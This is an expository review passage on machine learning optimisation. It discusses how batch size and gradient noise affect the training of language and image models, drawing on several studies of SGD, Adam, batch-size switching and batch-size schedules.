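A lower loss at large batch sizes has two possible explanations. Gradient noise might lead the network to a worse region, or it might only add fluctuations and slow its progress along the same path. To test this, Vyas and colleagues changed the batch size partway through training while keeping the learning rate fixed. One GPT-2 run went from 64 to 512 sequences per batch after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. Another went from 512 to 64 after 960 steps.

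When the batch grew, the loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of the run that had used large batches throughout, but shifted to the right because early noise had delayed it. For example, if the large-batch run had a loss of 3.5 at step 1,000, the switched run might reach 3.5 shortly after step 2,880 and continue as if it were at step 1,000. The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, however, joined the large-batch curve without any delay. When the batch shrank, the loss jumped and then followed the small-batch curve.

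A full test of timing needs these two runs and the two constant-batch runs. In single-pass training, early noise brought no lasting benefit, and the loss soon depended on the current batch size.

Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between predictions. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2. They trained a ResNet-18 for 12,000 steps and raised its batch size from 32 to 512 after step 1,500. Soon afterwards, at the same loss, its distance from a network trained with large batches throughout was almost the same as the distance between two large-batch networks with different random seeds. The distance was clearly larger when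 the batch size stayed at 32. The same pattern appeared with GPT-2.

Much larger language models show the same convergence in loss. In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.1 billion weights on up to a trillion tokens. In one run they raised the batch size in four stages, from 640 to 2,560 sequences. After each increase, the loss quickly matched that of a run that had used the larger batch from the start.

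They explain this with a law derived for linear regression. At a constant batch size B, the loss above its minimum after training time t is roughly

t^(−s) + ησ²/B,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and s is smaller for harder tasks. The first term is what remains to be learned, and the batch size does not affect it. Only the second term separates a small-batch run from a large-batch run. After the switch it shrinks as the effect of old noise fades, in one of their settings as the inverse square root of the time since the switch. The law explains why the loss catches up, but a linear model has no separate valleys, so it cannot show whether noise would choose between them.

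### The golden path and its limits

Vyas and colleagues call their interpretation the golden path hypothesis. They propose that in natural single-pass settings, SGD follows a noisy version of the path that noise-free gradient descent would take, and that both the loss and the predictions would return to that path once the noise drops. They contrast this with a "fork in the road", where noise leads to a different kind of solution, and believe ordinary repeated-pass training is usually like that.

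They prove part of the hypothesis for quadratic losses with noise of constant strength. The noise averages out, so the average weights follow exactly the path of gradient descent, but stronger noise raises the average loss. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the theorem leaves out the mechanism behind the flatness claim, in which noise moves training towards flatter regions.

The better evidence comes from real networks, but only from three datasets. Even the least noisy runs had some noise, with batches of 512 or 1,024 examples in the switching experiments, so extending the results to noise-free descent is an extrapolation. Vyas and colleagues accept that the hypothesis fails in toy problems where noise lets the weights escape a sharp minimum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* states a stricter version, that gradient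 descent never has a higher test loss than SGD from the same starting weights. Curves that match after a switch do not establish this for every step.

The hypothesis also does not cover the weights themselves. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied small linear networks that receive fresh examples at every step and should learn to copy their input. The simplest is a·b·x, which copies its input exactly when ab = 1. With noisy labels, the average squared gradient at such a pair of weights is 4(a² + b²), which is 8 for weights of 1 and 1 but about 400 for 10 and 0.1. SGD first reached a pair with ab = 1, then drifted along the curve of such pairs until both weights were 1 or both were −1. The network's function and test loss were the same everywhere on the curve.

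In networks with several outputs, the differences in noise between outputs also affected the weights. If the label noise of one output has 16 times the variance of another's, the first layer ends up stretching the matching input direction twice as much. Noise can therefore influence which weights training finds even in a single pass, but in these networks the choice of weights did not affect the predictions.

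The golden path also matters for the claim about early noise in ordinary training. In the repeated-pass runs of Vyas and colleagues, test performance closely matched that of the single-pass runs for most of training, then levelled off. Training before that point is nearly single-pass, since the network has not yet begun to memorise. If noise has no lasting effect during this stretch, its benefit should arise later, when the network starts to fit individual examples. But equal test performance does not prove that the networks were in the same state, and the CIFAR-10 experiments with early penalties found effects that appeared only later. Changing the noise during this stretch of a repeated-pass run would show whether it has a lasting effect.

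### Better per token or better per step

Many language-model studies report that small batches work as well as large ones or better, which seems to contradict Vyas and colleagues. As in the image experiments, most of the disagreement arises because the studies hold different things equal when they compare batch sizes. When Vyas and colleagues plotted their CIFAR-5m runs against the number of images instead of steps, the larger batches did worse.

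Small batches perform better than large ones on the same amount of data because they allow more steps. This saves computation but does not show that gradient noise leads to better solutions. For plain SGD, the two-regime account already predicts that different small batch sizes will give equal results after the same number of tokens.

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens each. They tuned the learning rate and averaging settings of four optimisers separately at each batch size. All four did best with the smallest batch, and the differences between them grew with batch size. However, the smallest batch gave about 1.2 million training steps, while the largest gave 286.

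Earlier researchers had found that very small batches perform badly, and Marek and colleagues traced this to a setting in Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by the root of a running average of its squared gradients, and β₂ is the share of that average it keeps at each step. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient loses half its influence after about 14 steps. That covers some 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512 but only 14 at a batch size of one. To keep the same memory in tokens, they change the setting to

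new β₂ = β₂^(new batch size / old batch size),

which gives 0.9999 for a batch of one. When they applied this rule to an earlier study in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than 128 and 256, the difference disappeared.

They then trained a model with 1.3 billion weights. Plain SGD, with a batch size of one and no momentum, matched a standard recipe of AdamW with a batch size of 512, and Adam with a batch size of one beat that recipe. The comparison favoured SGD, because they tried four learning rates for it but took the AdamW settings from earlier work. For GPT-2, they tuned the learning rate of every optimiser, and small batches then had no advantage in loss. Adam reached the same loss at both batch sizes, and SGD did slightly worse.

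### Adam's advantage over SGD

Gradient noise has also been a popular explanation for why Adam trains language models better than SGD. In 2020, one group argued that gradient noise in transformers often takes extreme values, which harm SGD more than Adam. Kunstner and colleagues undermined this explanation in 2023 by showing that Adam keeps its advantage in full-batch training, which has no minibatch noise.

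In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for conditions in which SGD does well. They trained a transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences. They searched over learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam, though less widely at the smallest and largest batches. Adam did about equally well at all three sizes. SGD with momentum came close to Adam at 64 and fell further behind as the batch grew. SGD finished ahead of Adam in a model with a billion weights, trained for 850,000 steps with batches of 16.

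With a fixed number of tokens, a batch of 1,024 allows a sixteenth as many steps as a batch of 64. SGD with large batches improved a great deal when it had more steps, so it had done poorly because it had too few. Adam needs fewer steps because it makes better use of a large batch.

Their explanation uses sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Suppose a weight's true gradient is a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise in one example. With a batch of one, the sign is right only slightly more often than wrong, and the average movement is 8% of the maximum. It rises to 31% with a batch of 16, 58% with 64 and almost 100% with 1,024. Quadrupling the batch roughly doubles the average movement until the sign is nearly always right. The average step of SGD is the same at every batch size, so its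 early progress depends on the number of steps.

On this account, noise is only an obstacle, and it slows Adam more than SGD. SGD's good results with small batches are therefore not evidence that noise helps.

### How batch noise changes Adam's bias

Noise might still affect the sharpness of the solutions Adam finds. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive such an effect. Adam keeps two running averages, one of gradients (with setting β₁, usually 0.9) and one of squared gradients (with β₂, often 0.95 or 0.999). Cattaneo and Shigida replace it with an algorithm that has no memory but takes an extra correction at each step, and average the correction over all possible batch orders. In simplified form, it acts like a penalty on sharpness with strength

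β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂) + (C₁ + C₂) × (noise scale / B),

where the noise scale is the noise-to-signal ratio of McCandlish and colleagues, and C₁ and C₂ depend on β₁ and β₂.

Without noise, only the first two terms remain. With β₁ = 0.9, they add up to 0 for β₂ = 0.9, −10 for β₂ = 0.95 and −990 for β₂ = 0.999. A negative penalty pushes the weights towards sharper regions, so full-batch Adam with its usual settings favours them. Noise pushes the weights towards flatter regions, and its effect also grows with β₂. The two effects balance when the batch size is about twice the noise scale. If the noise scale is 1,000 sequences, raising β₂ should increase sharpness at a batch size of 10,000 and reduce it at 200.

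Two experiments by Cattaneo and Shigida agree with the predicted reversal. In the first, they trained a small transformer on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. A larger β₂ mostly lowered the best validation perplexity at small batch sizes and raised it at large ones. In the second, they trained a model with 280 million weights on 25 billion tokens without repeating any data. The trends in validation loss and sharpness again reversed between the small and the large batch size.

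The derivation drops several terms and uses one average noise-to-signal ratio for all the weights, so it predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. It also approximates sharpness by the sum of the absolute gradient values, which measures slope and can differ from curvature away from a minimum.

Flatness could be useful in single-pass training for reasons other than test loss. Cattaneo and Shigida cite findings that sharper models lose more performance when their weights are stored at lower precision, and forget more during later training.

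With a batch of 100,000 tokens and the noise scales that McCandlish and colleagues measured in a language model, the ratio in the theory's formula would be 0.01 early in training and 1.5 on average, so noise would offset Adam's bias towards sharpness mainly after the early phase.

### Batch-size schedules in large runs

Like the developers of Llama 3, many others enlarge the batch during training, mainly to save computation. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, collected the published schedules, including these:

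| Model | Tokens per step, start | Tokens per step, end | When the batch grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 32,000 | 3.2 million | Over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens |
| PaLM | 1.05 million | 4.19 million | At steps 50,000 and 115,000 of 255,000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.5 million | 3 million | Halfway |
| Llama 3 405B | 4 million | 16 million | After 252 million and 2.87 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K2 | 67 million | 67 million | Never |
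| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Not published | 94.4 million | Not published |

The noisiest phase can be very short. In Llama 3, it lasted 252 million tokens, or about 63 steps. DeepSeek-V4, from 2026, was still trained with a growing batch size, but Kimi K2 shows that a large model can be trained without one.

Fazla and colleagues built a scheduler that increases the batch size as the weights move away from their initial values, and it did better than constant small or constant large batches. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) proposes increasing the batch size in steps, following an estimate of the best size for the amount of data used so far.

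Wang and colleagues found that the batch size should be increased late in training. In one series of runs, the best time to switch was after about 70% of the tokens, and in their larger models late switches consistently did better than early ones. Training for a long time with a small batch helps because it saves data and the extra noise disappears soon after the switch. This is almost the reverse of the claim that early noise itself improves generalisation.

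Li, Bu and Xu give a formula in which the best batch-size schedule depends on how the learning rate changes. If the learning rate stays constant, the batch should start at half its average size and grow steeply near the end. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, the batch should stay constant, and if it follows a cosine curve, the batch should shrink at the end. In the last two cases, the falling learning rate already suppresses late noise, so larger batches help less.

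They also tested whether temperature alone determines the outcome. For nine combinations of schedule and peak learning rate, they trained a model with 600 million weights twice, once lowering the learning rate and once enlarging the batch. Both runs used the same tokens, the same number of steps and the same ratio of learning rate to batch size at every step. Lowering the learning rate always gave a lower validation loss, by between 0.017 and 0.743. Part of the difference comes from the total distance the weights could travel. To match a learning rate that falls in a straight line to a tenth of its peak, the other run needs a constant rate of 0.39 times the peak, while the falling rate averages 0.55. The largest losses occurred at the lowest learning rates, where shorter travel would hurt most. The experiment used AdamW, for which the ratio is a poorer guide than for SGD, but it shows that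 two runs with equal temperatures can reach very different validation losses.

### Repeated passes over limited text

The single-pass argument holds only while there is fresh text to train on. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while the computation spent on pre-training grows fourfold. They therefore asked how to train a language model on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation.

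Repeating the training data brought back overfitting. In a model with 300 million weights, repetition lowered the validation loss at first, but too much of it raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay was between 0.8 and 3.2, depending on model size, compared with the usual 0.1. With that much regularisation, larger models again did better.

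They also trained several models separately and averaged their outputs, which lowered the loss further. The models differed in their starting weights, the order of the data, or both, and either difference alone gave most of the gain. Changing the data order changes only the random draws of gradient noise, so the noise was enough to produce models with usefully different predictions. This does not show that stronger noise produces better models.

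Their search did not cover batch size. The closest evidence is the repeated-pass GPT-2 experiment of Vyas and colleagues, in which small batches did better on 100 million tokens. That experiment used Adam without weight decay, so the noise may have given a benefit that strong weight decay would also give. Label smoothing replaced small batches in this way in the ImageNet runs of Shallue and colleagues. Comparing batch sizes on limited text, with weight decay tuned separately for each, would show whether noise still helps language models.
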